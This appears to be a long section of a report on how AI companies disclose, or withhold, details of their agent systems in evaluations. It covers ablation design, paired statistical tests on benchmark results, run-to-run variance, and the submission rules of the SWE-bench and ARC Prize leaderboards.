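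SAP also printed the formula that decides which waiting task goes next:

score = base × (1 + time bonus) + progress.

Each task's score starts at 1, 2 or 3 for low, medium or high priority. The time bonus is 0.1 × (a − 1), where a is the task's age divided by the average age in the queue, and it is zero when a is below 1. A partly finished task gets up to 0.5 more. Dhanyamraju and colleagues present the time bonus as a safeguard against starvation, in which a low-priority task never gets its turn. But an unstarted low-priority task matches a new high-priority one only when a reaches 21, and a cannot exceed the number of tasks in the queue. If fewer than 21 tasks are waiting and urgent ones keep arriving, the low-priority task may wait forever. Readers can find this weakness because SAP published numbers that many companies would have kept private.

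The study's main results are harder to check. With 200 agents available, ReAct gave more complete answers than the planning system on complex scenarios (82% against 73%), on scenarios with a faulty first response (59% against 32%) and on simple ones (54% against 36%). These percentages depend on the withheld answer files, which contain the information each mock agent holds and the words that trigger its release. Both systems were tested with the same files, so a fault in them is more likely to distort the percentages than to change which system ranks first. That ranking is uncertain anyway, because the 95% intervals overlap in all three cases, so a replication that put the planning system ahead would not clearly contradict SAP.

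Permute's agent attempted each of 54 questions five times and answered correctly in 258 of the 270 attempts. Its average score, with each of the 12 datasets weighted equally, was 94.67%, compared with 55.51% for the benchmark's reference agent. Torres and Mills describe the results as "externally validated" but do not name the validator in their statement. If the validation was sound, readers can accept the score without knowing how the system works.

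Readers cannot credit Permute's learned method with the whole 39-point lead, because the reference agent also used an older model and a different harness. A fairer comparison is with Core, Permute's agent without the learned method, which scored 84.13% using the same model, Claude Opus 5. The full system succeeded in 22 more attempts than Core, equivalent to four or five questions going from always wrong to always right. Three datasets account for about 9.4 points of the 10.5-point difference. To learn from this gain, readers need to know what the learned method is, but Permute discloses only part of it.

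### Omissions missing from the statements

Torres and Mills list the source code and "certain implementation details, including hyperparameter configurations" as withheld. They leave a more important omission off that list, which is how their method obtains the two sets of weights it starts from. These weights measure how strongly each piece of data supports or opposes a given business role, such as identifying a customer. The method uses them to learn which columns and records play that role, even when two departments use different names for it. The equations explain only what the system does with the weights, so a reader with every hyperparameter would still have to invent a way to produce them. Torres and Mills acknowledge this in an appendix of proofs, where they note that the results do not assume access to the mechanisms behind the weights.

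Their assurance about the benchmark is also incomplete, because it does not cover the training data. The validation rules barred the system from seeing the correct answers and barred benchmark-specific information from its inputs and prompts. But part of the system learns recurring kinds of question during training. If Permute trained that part on the 54 benchmark questions, the score would be much weaker evidence of how well the system answers new questions. The source of the training questions therefore meets the test of materiality, and Permute could state it in one sentence without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

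Xiaohongshu's paper also gives more detail about a helper model than about the model that writes the app's code. Wang and colleagues report the learning rate and the number of training passes for the helper, which sorts requirements into categories of screen component. They say that users can choose the model that writes the code, with Claude and Gemini as examples, but not which model they used in their tests.

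They also leave out how many versions of the helper they tried. They varied the training settings, scored the resulting models on about 36 test documents, kept the best and reported its score on the same documents. Choosing the best version this way inflates its score, as it did with the 20 versions of Tally. They also don't say how many corrections engineers made during the tests of app behaviour. The system passed 15 of these 20 tests, but engineers stepped in at several checkpoints to fix obvious errors before anyone graded the code. Readers need the number of corrections to judge how well the system performed, and publishing it would not reveal a trade secret.

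SAP's instructions are careful, but a replicator would still have trouble following them. The orchestrators ran at temperature 0, while the mock agents used the default settings of their client software, which is part of the withheld code. The instructions also refer to five types of scenario in an appendix, but these don't include simple scenarios. Simple scenarios produced the study's most striking drop, from over 90% with fewer than ten agents to 54% and 36% with 200. The main text defines them as tasks for one to three agents, so a careful reader can fill the gap. SAP would probably have caught both problems by asking a colleague from another team to follow the instructions before publication.

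### The reasons

The reason Torres and Mills give for withholding information, "because the system is currently proprietary", is circular because it restates that they are withholding it without explaining why. Readers cannot tell whether Permute fears a competitor, has promised a customer confidentiality or has not had time to tidy the code. The word "currently" suggests that the company might release more later, but Torres and Mills give no date or condition.

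SAP's reason identifies a harm, the exposure of product information, but Dhanyamraju and colleagues apply it to everything they withhold. It fits the original user stories well but the code less well, because they have already published the prompts and described how the orchestrators work. Perhaps the code contains internal interfaces or customer-specific logic. If so, saying that would have made the reason convincing. Wang and colleagues give a better reason for withholding their data than for withholding their code. Their test cases come from requirement documents for a real app and contain sensitive product information, which is a reason readers can assess. For the code, they cite only "proprietary and confidentiality constraints".

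Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei withhold prompts, raw model messages, images, layouts and local file paths "for security and third-party service reasons". Security is a plausible reason to withhold the file paths, and a contract with the model's provider might prevent release of the raw messages. Publishing the full text of a prompt that asks a model to look for missing beams seems to pose no danger, especially as most of it is already in the paper. They give no reason for withholding the code and the program that generated the test drawings.

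### What the omissions do to the claims

Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei, however, are the clearest of the six about the consequences of withholding. They explain that outsiders can verify the reported totals from the released material but cannot recompute the detections or run the whole workflow. For example, they report that the system found 998 of the 1,082 columns in the 50 drawings reserved for the final test. A reader can add up the results for each drawing and confirm the total of 998, but has to trust their report that the system really found those columns.

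The paper also marks each gap in its printed prompts, and a note in one prompt explains that the missing part contains general rules for editing the model. It identifies the exact model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the version of the prompts. It states that the excerpts "document prompt structure but do not permit exact replication". An abridged prompt without that warning would be worse than no prompt, because someone trying to replicate the result might copy it, get a lower score and blame the method.

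Once the drawings are public, other researchers will be able to run their own systems on them and examine a limitation that Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei point out. The same program generated the development drawings and the final test drawings, and the detection rules are based on the same assumptions about how engineers draw. The scores may therefore be too optimistic for plans from a real design office. Readers learn more about what the score means from this admission than they would from the generator's source code.

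Wei and Shu have the longest list of omissions and the least convincing account of their effect. One omission weakens their claim to have a falsifiable theory, although they insist that the omissions "are not a weakness in the paper's logic". Their central proposition predicts that a student model that learns to imitate a teacher built with their protections will be less capable, be less stable or need "disproportionate hidden burden" to keep up. Burden is supposed to measure how destabilizing each step of the model's internal processing is, but they withhold the function that defines it. If an experimenter trained a student that matched the teacher in both capability and stability, a defender of the theory could still reply that the student carried a hidden burden, and nobody could check without the definition.

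The last item on their list is "empirical results not yet cleared for public release". Readers can't tell whether such results exist or whether they support the theory. If the authors had already run the proposed experiments and seen the theory fail, presenting its hypotheses as open would be misleading. They could have ruled this out by stating whether anyone had run the experiments, without publishing any figures.

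A paper can lack evidence for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Wang and colleagues conclude that structured pipelines like theirs "substantially outperform free-form prompting workflows", but they report no test of free-form prompting, and publishing all their code and data would not supply one. Their experiments do support the narrower claim that fine-tuning improved the helper model. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned categories, rose from 0.568 to 0.743 on text alone and from 0.211 to 0.848 with images included. Gains this large would probably remain even if choosing the best version inflated the scores somewhat. Another team could test the idea on its own documents, since the underlying Qwen models are publicly available.

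### Private data and missing prompts

In *Split the Labor*, Wu argues that a company may withhold its private case records, even though outsiders then can't replicate the numbers, but that everything else "can and should be released", including the prompts, the model and its settings, the estimation and scoring code, the data splits and the random seeds. Wu thinks a venue with a reproducibility checklist will accept private data but "will not accept missing prompts".

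Wu does not defend the distinction at length, but there is a good reason for it. If the records are private, other researchers can still test the method on similar records, but they cannot simply replace a missing prompt, because a new prompt may amount to a new method. SAP's statement fits this rule, but Xiaohongshu's does not, because Wang and colleagues print none of their prompts.

The rule suits papers that ask others to adopt a method. It is too strict for a company that only reports a product's score on a public test, where one sentence describing what the prompt contains is usually enough. It may also be too lenient about data. When a company writes both the questions and the answer key and publishes neither, outsiders can't check the key for errors. Publishing a few complete examples would reduce this problem but not remove it. SAP's fullest example includes the expected answers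 for only one of its six agents.

Wu's own paper does not yet meet the standard. Wu admits in the same passage that the prompts, data split and seeds "are not yet included". Wu also counts the model among the details already given, but the configuration section describes it only as a hosted instruction-tuned language model. The admission is still useful because readers know what to ask for and can see that Wu considers the omission a fault. It also shows that readers can learn little about what a paper discloses from its commitment to openness.

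Wu published the complete rule for combining evidence, which is more informative than most released code. The system reads each record separately. A record that names a reason counts as 1.0 if it is long enough and the model can ground its answer in the text. Weaker evidence counts as 0.3 or nothing. The system reports any reason whose total reaches 1.0. Wu set these weights by hand, then used them to show the rule's flaws.

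Suppose two records name the same reason, and each counts 1.0. The total is 2.0 whether the case has three records or six. But in the six-record case, four records failed to support that reason, compared with one in the three-record case. Wu assumes that the reason applies in 20% of cases, and that a record names it 90% of the time when it applies and 20% of the time when it does not. If the records are independent, Bayes' rule gives a probability that the reason applies of about 39% with three records and 0.1% with six. The scoring rule treats the two cases alike, so the same total represents weaker evidence as the number of records grows. Readers can follow this criticism, and apply it to other systems that add up warning signs, without seeing the private records.

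Wu is equally open about the test. Of 1,000 labelled cases, 162 passed the eligibility filter, and only 33 of those were left for evaluation. Reading the records separately and adding a fallback guess scored 0.614 on the main measure, the same as putting them all into one prompt. The filter also removed every case in which the right answer was that no reason could be determined, so the test cannot show whether being able to decline helps the system. Readers can understand these facts without the missing prompts, and would be more likely to misjudge the system if they had the prompts but not the facts.

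### A vague statement made specific

A boilerplate disclosure statement could be reused in another company's paper with only the name changed. A useful one lists the specific items withheld and the reason for each, along with the conclusions that are weaker as a result and what a replicator could still do. SAP's statement comes closest to this, although it gives the same reason for withholding five different items.

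The statement from Xiaohongshu is nearer to the ritual kind. Wang and colleagues say that they cannot release the code, data or test cases. They add that they have "explicitly specified" their metrics, criteria and procedures "to support conceptual replication", and that this provides "meaningful evidence" for their claims. They do not say which claims, or what a conceptual replication would consist of. A specific version might read as follows, where M, N and K stand for facts that only the authors know, and the reason for withholding the code is a guess:

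> We withhold the source code because competitors could reuse it, and the requirement documents, designs and test cases because they contain sensitive product information. We publish the component categories, the fine-tuning settings and the four groups of visual checks, but not the individual checks. Model M wrote the code in all our tests. We tried N fine-tuning settings and chose the best using the same documents that produced our published F1 scores, so those scores are probably too high. Engineers made K corrections during the 20 tests of app behaviour, so the 75% pass rate reflects their work as well as the system's. We did not test free-form prompting and cannot say whether our pipeline is better. Other teams can fine-tune the same public models on their own requirement documents, using our categories, to see whether the F1 score improves, but they would need the test cases to check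 our pass rate or our visual scores of 83% to 89%.

This version is longer than the original, but it reveals no code or product plans. While writing it, the authors would also have had to notice that they had no evidence for their claim about free-form prompting.

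## What ablations and failure counts show about a closed system

A company that credits its score to a private component can support the claim with an ablation, without publishing the component. Suppose Tally's maker switches off what it calls an "evidence planner", runs the same 100 questions again and reports that the score fell from 71 to 60. If the drop is too large to be chance and nothing else changed, readers learn that Tally's version of the planner raised the score with this model on these questions. That result can help the maker decide whether to keep the planner, but it is less useful to readers, who know the planner only by name.

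The name "planner" is the maker's summary of what the part does. The planner might also contain a page of hints about accounting rules, and switching it off would remove the hints too. If the planner were public, readers could look for such alternative explanations of the ablation result and test them.

### From the removed part to the idea behind it

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) reports an ablation of its monitor, and the result differs from what the name suggests. The monitor checks what an agent's tools return for correctly formatted results that cannot be true, such as a negative price. When it finds one, it attaches a note that identifies the problem and lists other tools the agent could try. In tests with injected faults, four models completed 35 of 320 runs without the monitor and 90 with it.

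In further tests on 114 pairs of runs, a note without the list of tools did no better than no note, and restoring the list raised the number of completed runs from 30 to 43. Giving the same number of warnings at other moments made no detectable difference, although the test could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points. If the monitor had been private and its makers had published only the main comparison, readers would probably have wrongly credited the gain to the detection of faults, even though the ablation was correct.

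Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, express the problem as a formula. Let μ(d, r) be the average result with a rule d for when to intervene and a response r, meaning what the intervention tells the agent and lets it do. The old system uses d₀ and r₀, and the new one uses d₁ and r₁. Then

μ(d₁, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₀) = [μ(d₁, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₁)] + [μ(d₀, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₀)].

An ablation of the whole package measures only the combined effect of changing the rule for when to intervene and changing the response, so the same total could come from either change. If the old system never intervenes, changing its response alone has no effect, and the whole difference is attributed to the rule. To measure how well a monitor chooses when to intervene, an experimenter has to compare it with another system that also intervenes, for example at random. Zhang and Chang examined 33 comparisons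 that measured completed tasks and found documentation that the response was kept the same in only nine. They selected the studies for particular purposes, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field.

Whether an idea works can also depend on how it is implemented. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested agents that had to find and run published scientific models, and varied five settings in every combination. Prompting the agent to verify its answer had the smallest effect of the five, raising the share of runs that checked the answer against a reference only from 19% to 22%. When the agent instead had a tool that scored its current answer, that share roughly tripled, and scores rose on every task for both models tested. (The tool used the true answers, so a real product would have to offer something weaker.) A company that removed a verification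 prompt and saw no loss would therefore have shown that its prompt didn't help, but little about verification in general.

An ablation's result also depends on how hard the test is. Suppose a component makes 30% of the tasks that would otherwise fail succeed, and makes 10% of those that would otherwise succeed fail. Adding it gains 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 22 points if the system solves 20% of tasks without it, but loses 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points if the system solves 80%. Panthi and Abdelfattah saw a similar pattern with their monitor, which gained 15 to 28 points where agents without it completed at most 16% of tasks, and at most about six points where most tasks succeeded anyway. Tally's customers may ask easier questions than those in the benchmark, so the planner that helped on the benchmark might not help them.

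Unreported trials weaken an ablation as well. Tally's maker could switch off ten parts, one at a time, and publish only the removal that hurt most. If none of the parts mattered and the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one passing the usual 5% significance test would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Listing every trial takes little space and reveals little about the system. *The Little Scientist* (2026) includes a registry with one line for each of its eleven experimental arms, such as "prediction post-mortems removed". It also marks one arm as exploratory and disclosed only afterwards.

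### ChromaFlow's lost two questions

*ChromaFlow* (Mittal, 2026) reports an experiment in which more orchestration seemed to make an agent worse. The agent, from Octave-X, plans its work, searches the web, reads documents, runs code and checks its answers. Mittal describes its layers in general terms and says some proprietary orchestration components are not released in full. Mittal tested it on the 53 validation questions in Level 1 of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Level 1 is the easiest, with questions that take at most about five steps.

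Mittal ran all 53 questions three times: with a baseline version, with a "recovery" version that had expanded orchestration, and later under stricter controls. A traceback is the error report a program prints when something in it fails.

| | Baseline | Expanded orchestration | Later run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29 of 53 (54.7%) | 27 of 53 (50.9%) | 30 of 53 (56.6%) |
| Questions without a final answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
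| Total attempts | 57 | 58 | 59 |
| Total time | 6,654 s | 7,231 s | 5,438 s |
| Tracebacks | 62 | 141 | not reported |
| Mentions of timeouts in the logs | 769 | 939 | not reported |
| Mentions of tool failures in the logs | 170 | 282 | not reported |
| Estimated cost at the priority rate | $197.32 | $231.55 | $185.80 |

The controls are specific and reveal nothing valuable. Mittal disabled "direct solver" paths and prohibited task-specific answer patches and routing by task number. For the later run, Mittal also disabled learning during the evaluation and automatic policy loading, and prohibited rerunning individual tasks or tuning the system midway. The system searched through Bing, after a check that the search service was working. Readers have to trust these assurances, but they know exactly what Mittal is claiming.

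Mittal calls the fall from 29 to 27 correct answers a "negative ablation" and makes it the paper's central result. Whether a two-question difference is enough to support this result depends on how the answers to individual questions changed, which Mittal reports. Both versions answered the same 23 questions correctly and the same 20 incorrectly. The expanded version got six questions wrong that the baseline got right, and four right that the baseline got wrong.

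The exact McNemar test, a standard method for comparing two systems on the same questions, uses these counts as follows:

1. Set aside the 43 questions with the same outcome in both runs, since they favour neither version.
2. Assume that the added orchestration made no difference. Each of the ten remaining questions was then equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss.
3. Work out the probability of four or fewer heads in ten tosses. It is (1 + 10 + 45 + 120 + 210)/2¹⁰ = 386/1,024, or about 0.377.
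4. Double it, because an equally uneven split in the other direction would be just as surprising. The result is p ≈ 0.75.

If the extra orchestration had no effect, the ten changed questions would still split six to four or more unevenly about three times in four. Only a split of nine to one or ten to nothing would have been significant at the 5% level. The negative ablation result therefore can't be distinguished from no effect, but it doesn't establish that the orchestration was harmless, since an approximate 95% interval for its effect runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 8.

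Rerunning the same system would also have changed some answers. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) put the 53 Level 1 questions to two OpenAI models with web search, 64 times each. If a model answers a question correctly with probability q, the chance that one of two runs gets it right and the other gets it wrong is 2q(1 − q). Their published variances imply that this would happen on about six of the 53 questions with GPT-5 and about eight with GPT-4o. ChromaFlow is a different system, but ordinary variation between runs could plausibly account for most of its ten changes.

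Mittal gives no such counts for the later run, so readers can't repeat the calculation with its actual split. They don't need the split for the comparison with the baseline, because the totals differ by one question and the test then gives p = 1 however many questions changed. The totals for the expanded version and the later run differ by three, so p is at least 0.25. Two single runs on the same questions can't differ significantly at the 5% level unless their totals differ by at least six questions, which here is 11 points.

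Mittal calls the later run's one-question gain too small for a broad claim about capability, yet concludes from the two-question loss that extra orchestration "degraded the full run". This accurately describes the two scores, but as a claim about how orchestration affects ChromaFlow, it needs the same caution as the gain.

### Other questions the ChromaFlow paper leaves open

A larger difference between the scores would not have shown which change caused it, because Mittal doesn't list the changes in the expanded version and the two runs used different random seeds. The later run changed the search arrangements and several policies, and Mittal doesn't say whether it kept the expanded orchestration. For the next comparison, Mittal recommends identical seeds, prompts, routing rules, tools and scoring code, recorded beforehand in a frozen manifest with hashes.

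Mittal also doesn't name the underlying model or say that all three runs used the same one. Readers need this information to judge how well ChromaFlow's orchestration works. On these questions, Mustahsan and colleagues measured an average of 62.3% for GPT-5 with web search and 22.7% for GPT-4o with web search. They used a language model to grade the answers, so the comparison is rough. Still, a score of 55% would suggest that ChromaFlow's orchestration is very effective if the underlying model is GPT-4o, but useless or harmful if it is GPT-5.

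In the cost table, Mittal reports that the later run used 11,619,201 input tokens and 95,921 output tokens. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5 pro* lists prices of $15 per million input tokens and $120 per million output tokens. At those prices, the input would cost $174.29 and the output $11.51. The total, $185.80, matches Mittal's priority estimate to the cent. This hints that the run used GPT-5 pro, but Mittal could have applied those prices to another model's tokens.

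The same figure contradicts the paper's text. Mittal writes that the later run came "at substantially higher token-log cost", but $185.80 is 6% less than the baseline's $197.32 and 20% less than the expanded version's cost. The later run was also 18% faster than the baseline. Perhaps Mittal estimated the earlier costs by another method, or was comparing the run with a figure that isn't in the paper. Readers can't tell whether the improved later run cost more or less than the earlier ones.

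The error counts are hard to interpret for a different reason. Timeouts appear 769 times in the baseline's logs across 57 attempts, or about 13 times per attempt, so each mention can't represent a separate failed task. One broken service might produce dozens of tracebacks on a single question. The 79 additional tracebacks in the expanded run could come from most of the questions or from just one, and Mittal acknowledges that the counts depend on how much the software logs. All three counts rose along with time and cost, so the expanded run probably went less smoothly, but a temporary problem at a search provider could also have caused that.

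Mittal concludes that "reliability improved under tighter controls", although there are no error counts for the later run. That run produced a final answer to every question, but so did the other two, and giving an answer is a weak sign of reliability. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports on a model that submitted work in every trial, but an external check accepted only 44% of the submissions.

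### Data about behaviour

To answer most of these questions, readers mainly need better records of what ChromaFlow did, not an explanation of how its orchestration works. The table lists the records that would help and what Mittal provides.

| Data | What readers can work out from it | In Mittal's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Paired outcomes: right in both, wrong in both, gained, lost | Whether a difference could be chance | For the baseline and expanded version only |
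| Several full runs of each version, with every score | How much the score varies when nothing changes | One full run of each |
| Cost, estimated the same way each time | Whether a gain required more spending | Given, but at odds with the text |
| Time per task and in total | Whether customers would wait longer | Given for all three runs |
| Attempts per task and the rule for counting them | Whether extra tries explain a gain | Totals only |
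| Failure categories, with the number of tasks in each | How widespread a fault was and whether it cost any answers | Log mentions for two runs |

Reporting paired outcomes takes only four numbers, and they can make a modest-looking result convincing. With one of the models in Panthi and Abdelfattah's main test, out of 80 tasks, the monitor gained 15 and lost two, which gives p ≈ 0.002. Paired outcomes can also reveal harm that doesn't show in the totals. On tasks without injected faults, agents completed 74 of 114 runs with the monitor and 74 without it, but the monitor rescued five runs and spoiled five others.

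Repeated runs matter even on large tests. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times in each configuration on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst run of the same configuration ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove it. Results on individual tasks can also vary when the average is steady. In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of a coding agent had nearly the same overall quality score, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But of the 32 test cases, the agent passed only 15 in every run, failed one in every run, and had mixed results on the other 16. A company could publish how many tasks its system always, sometimes and never solves without revealing anything about how it solves them.

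Wiedmann and colleagues found that about five runs per configuration were enough, on average, to tell their configurations apart. At Mittal's estimated prices, five runs of both the baseline and the expanded version would cost about $2,100. If ChromaFlow varies as much as the models that Mustahsan and colleagues tested, five runs of each would reduce the margin of error from run-to-run variation to two or three questions. A true loss of two questions could still go undetected, so Octave-X would need more runs or questions to confirm an effect that small.

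Failure counts have to appear beside any score that leaves out failed runs. Wiedmann and colleagues gave unfinished runs no score but reported how many there were. With their two smaller models, allowing more time increased the share of runs that finished but lowered the average score of finished runs. Someone who saw only the average would have concluded that extra time made the agents worse, even though some of the additional finished runs might have produced nothing with less time.

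The most useful failure categories describe what an outsider would see: no answer, a wrong answer, a timeout, an unavailable tool or an exhausted budget. Authors can state how many tasks fell into each category and how many of those ended in a wrong answer. Categories named after internal components would be less informative to readers and would also reveal more to competitors.

Data about behaviour can still offer clues about the underlying model, as the match with GPT-5 pro's prices suggests. A company that has promised not to name its model supplier could round its costs and leave out exact token counts. Full traces reveal far more about a system, but some leaderboards require them.

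### An ablation planned in advance

*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) offers a better experimental design for a partly private system. Moutesidis describes the system, an agent that looks for security flaws, only conceptually. The experiment ablates a checking stage in which a second model reviews each proposed finding and ordinary code acts on its verdict.

In an earlier pilot, Moutesidis ran five versions of the system three times each and noticed that every run of the full version scored above every run of the version without the checking stage. Chance could easily produce such a result. If two versions don't differ, there are 20 equally likely ways to divide the six ranks between them, and in two of these one version takes the top three. The chance of a clean separation is therefore one in ten. Five versions make ten pairs, so one clean separation was expected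 by chance, and exactly one appeared. Moutesidis also had a language model carry out a critical review, which found that the scoring rules had been written after the runs and fitted to them.

Moutesidis then preregistered a new study, writing down the plan before collecting the data. It compared ten runs with the checking stage and ten without it, in a random order fixed in advance. Each run started with a fresh copy of the target application and no memory of earlier runs. The two versions had the same prompt apart from one sentence that turned the stage off. The plan specified the outcomes and statistical tests, and allowed a run to be excluded only if the infrastructure failed. One of the main outcomes was a count from the system's own records, which required no judgment.

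Moutesidis published a list of the study's departures from its plan. For example, both prompts gained the same safety instruction after run 11, and Moutesidis checked the main outcome separately for the runs before and after the change. Readers who know about such a change can decide how much it matters, but they can't do this for ChromaFlow's unlisted changes.

This study switched off the reviewing model and the code together, so it could not separate their effects. A second preregistered study tested four versions of the system, with neither part, only the code, only the reviewing model, or both. This let Moutesidis measure what each part contributed with and without the other. The versions correspond to the four combinations of rule and response in Zhang and Chang's notation. Each ran five times on each of two applications, for 40 runs in total. The design did not require publishing the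 code or the reviewing model's prompt.

The evidence has weaknesses that more disclosure would not fix. The same person built the system, ran the studies and reported them. Models from the same family as the agent judged some of the outcomes, and a planned human check had not yet happened. The agent could also read the sentence that turned the stage off, which may itself have changed its behavior.

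Even the four-version study tests only one reviewing model with one prompt. It would come closer to testing review itself if it included a placebo stage that made the same number of model calls and rejected the same number of findings, but chose them at random. If the real reviewer did better than the placebo, its advantage would have to come from which findings it rejected. The private prompt might still contain hints about the applications used in the test. To rule that out, someone else would have to build a reviewer from the published description and see whether it also helped.

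## What leaderboards, conferences and reporting standards require

Octave-X decided for itself how much to report about ChromaFlow. Leaderboard and conference organizers can limit that choice by rejecting entries that leave out too much, but their requirements vary. Some have admitted closed systems with hardly any description, some refuse any entrant who won't publish code, and one organization does both on different leaderboards.

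### SWE-bench before and after November 2025

The maintainers of SWE-bench, a collection of real bug fixes, host several leaderboards, including Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks). For about two years, a company could enter a private system by submitting its output and the logs of the test runs. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) points out that entrants did not have to explain how they had obtained their results. Martinez and Franch do not call this a weakness, because it let start-ups and large firms show what their technology could do while protecting their intellectual property.

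The maintainers later asked submitters to disclose more. According to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, a summary of the public repository that holds the entries, each submission must include a human-readable reasoning trace of the system's intermediate steps, produced during the run. The maintainers wanted insight into how systems behave without requiring anyone to release code. The requirement is fairly generous to companies, since a trace can show that an agent searched for a file and edited it without revealing the rule that made it search.

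*What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) lists several studies in which other researchers used what entrants had published. One examined the complete traces and test logs of eight agents on Verified. Another checked 251 patches from an early entry by hand and found that 12.75% were wrong although they had passed the tests. That check needed only the patches, so researchers could have done it equally well on a closed system's entry.

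However, a trace covers only the run that the entrant chose to submit. A company could try its agent with five models and submit only the best result, with an accurate trace. Martinez and Franch warn that such selection may be hiding how much results vary. They cite Princeton University as a better example because its team entered mini-SWE-agent, a very simple agent, 21 times, each with a different model.

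On November 18, 2025, the maintainers restricted two of the boards, Verified and Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. According to SourcePulse, both now accept submissions only from academic teams and research institutions with open-source methods and peer-reviewed publications. A trace is no longer enough to get a private agent onto either board. The rule also excludes companies that disclose everything. In March 2025 the small company Augment Code held the top score on Verified with an agent whose code it had published, and ByteDance later reused part of that code in its own entry. Today a company in Augment's position would need an academic partner to enter, and even that might not be enough.

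SWE-bench still accepts closed models. Its page for the Verified board describes a separate set of results for which its own team runs every model inside mini-SWE-agent, with only a command line. This is now the default view of Verified, and SWE-bench marks the runs that its team performed or checked. Readers can therefore still look up a closed model from Anthropic or OpenAI, but they can no longer learn from new entries how well a company's private software uses that model.

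The mini-SWE-agent results also show that a useful disclosure can be short. Each result lists the agent's version number, and the maintainers warn that results from versions 1 and 2 may not be comparable. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's text reply and set the temperature to zero where possible, while version 2 uses the model's built-in tool calling and does not set the temperature.

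Requirements are lighter on the Multimodal board, where bug reports include images. SWE-bench's *Submit to Multimodal Leaderboard* asks for a description of the system and a small file. The example file has three fields: a name, a link, and whether the system is open source. Entrants send their answers to the maintainers' server for scoring, so the maintainers can vouch for the score even though they know little about the system that produced it.

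### Who entered and what they left out

Martinez and Franch did their two studies before the restriction, so the studies describe the entries accepted while submission was open. The later study covers every entry up to September 18, 2025. By then, companies had made 74 of the 133 entries on Verified, and purely academic teams had made 42. Scores are the percentage of tasks solved.

| Board | Open-source entries | Median | Best | Closed entries | Median | Best |
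|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 53 | 30.3 | 60.3 | 26 | 35.7 | 55.0 |
| Verified | 82 | 46.1 | 75.2 | 51 | 52.2 | 76.8 |

The closed systems' higher medians are weak evidence that private engineering is better. Many open entries are early academic work from when models were worse, and Princeton's 21 entries deliberately include weak models. The best open and closed entries had similar scores. In the earlier study, whose data end in July 2025, the best open entry on Verified was two points ahead of the best closed one. By September, the best closed entry led by 1.6 points.

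Documentation was often sparse. Eighteen of the 133 Verified entries and nine of the 79 Lite entries did not name a model. For the earlier study, Martinez and Franch tried to classify each system's architecture by whether people had fixed the sequence of steps in advance and how many agents it used. Even after reading submission files, company websites, blogs and LinkedIn posts, they could not classify 16 of 99 Verified entries and ten Lite entries. In one case they relied on a founder's post on X, which described the product as a workflow engine and not a coding agent.

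Some of these entries took first place. Until January 2025, every system that took the lead on Verified either used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or did not name its model. On Lite, the company Isoform took first place that month by solving 55% of the tasks, and the two studies' tables imply that it disclosed neither its model nor enough about its architecture to classify. Readers could learn almost nothing about how to achieve a similar result.

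The new rule would have excluded most of the 133 Verified entries, including 28 open-source entries from companies. At most 51 entries were both open source and connected to a university, and some of those would have lacked a peer-reviewed paper. The best score from a purely academic team was 67.6%, nine points below the leading company's 76.8%, so anyone using the restricted board to judge how good coding agents had become would have underestimated them.

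### ARC Prize's three tracks

The puzzle games on which GPT-6 Astra scored so differently in two harnesses come from ARC Prize, which has separate tracks for closed models, community projects and prize entries. Its first public leaderboard was stricter than its present one. In *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, ARC Prize promised to publish verified high scores alongside reproducible open-source code.

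The Verified leaderboard now accepts closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. ARC Prize tests them itself on semi-private tasks, which the companies must agree not to retain. It uses its own open-source software and states the model, reasoning level and token limits in public configuration files. It turns tools off unless the configuration file lists them. It also labels the harness behind each ARC-AGI-3 score and publishes replays of the games.

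A commercial provider qualifies only if its API earns more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that a company with so many paying customers is under pressure to build models that work in general, and so is less likely to tune one to the benchmark. This is only partly convincing, because although customers would notice a model that could only solve puzzles, a rich company can train on puzzles like the benchmark's and still keep the model good at other tasks. A better defence of this track is that ARC Prize controls most of the harness, so the secret part is largely confined to the model. The provider adapter weakens that defence a little, because it carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read.

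A small company with a private harness faces much stricter terms. If Tally's maker built a puzzle-solving agent, it would have to publish everything needed to run it before ARC Prize would consider verifying the score. Staff would then review the code and run it from a notebook, which must finish within 12 hours. They would accept the result only if the scores on public and semi-private tasks roughly agreed. Because the two sets differ in difficulty, the scores may differ by up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. An agent tuned to the public tasks would tend to fail this check, which doesn't require reading any code.

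ARC Prize's rule on open code is also meant to protect its semi-private puzzles. If a harness ran on a company's own server, the company would receive the puzzles, and nobody outside could tell whether it had stored them. ARC Prize says it rarely verifies submissions that have to send data to an untrusted API.

ARC Prize's written rules do not always match its published results. It caps spending at $10,000 for each semi-private run, yet all twelve GPT-6 Astra runs it reported in September cost more, up to nearly $50,000. It warns that some previously verified results may not meet its current criteria, which may explain the difference. It also bases each score on a single run, so its scores come without a measure of how much they would vary.

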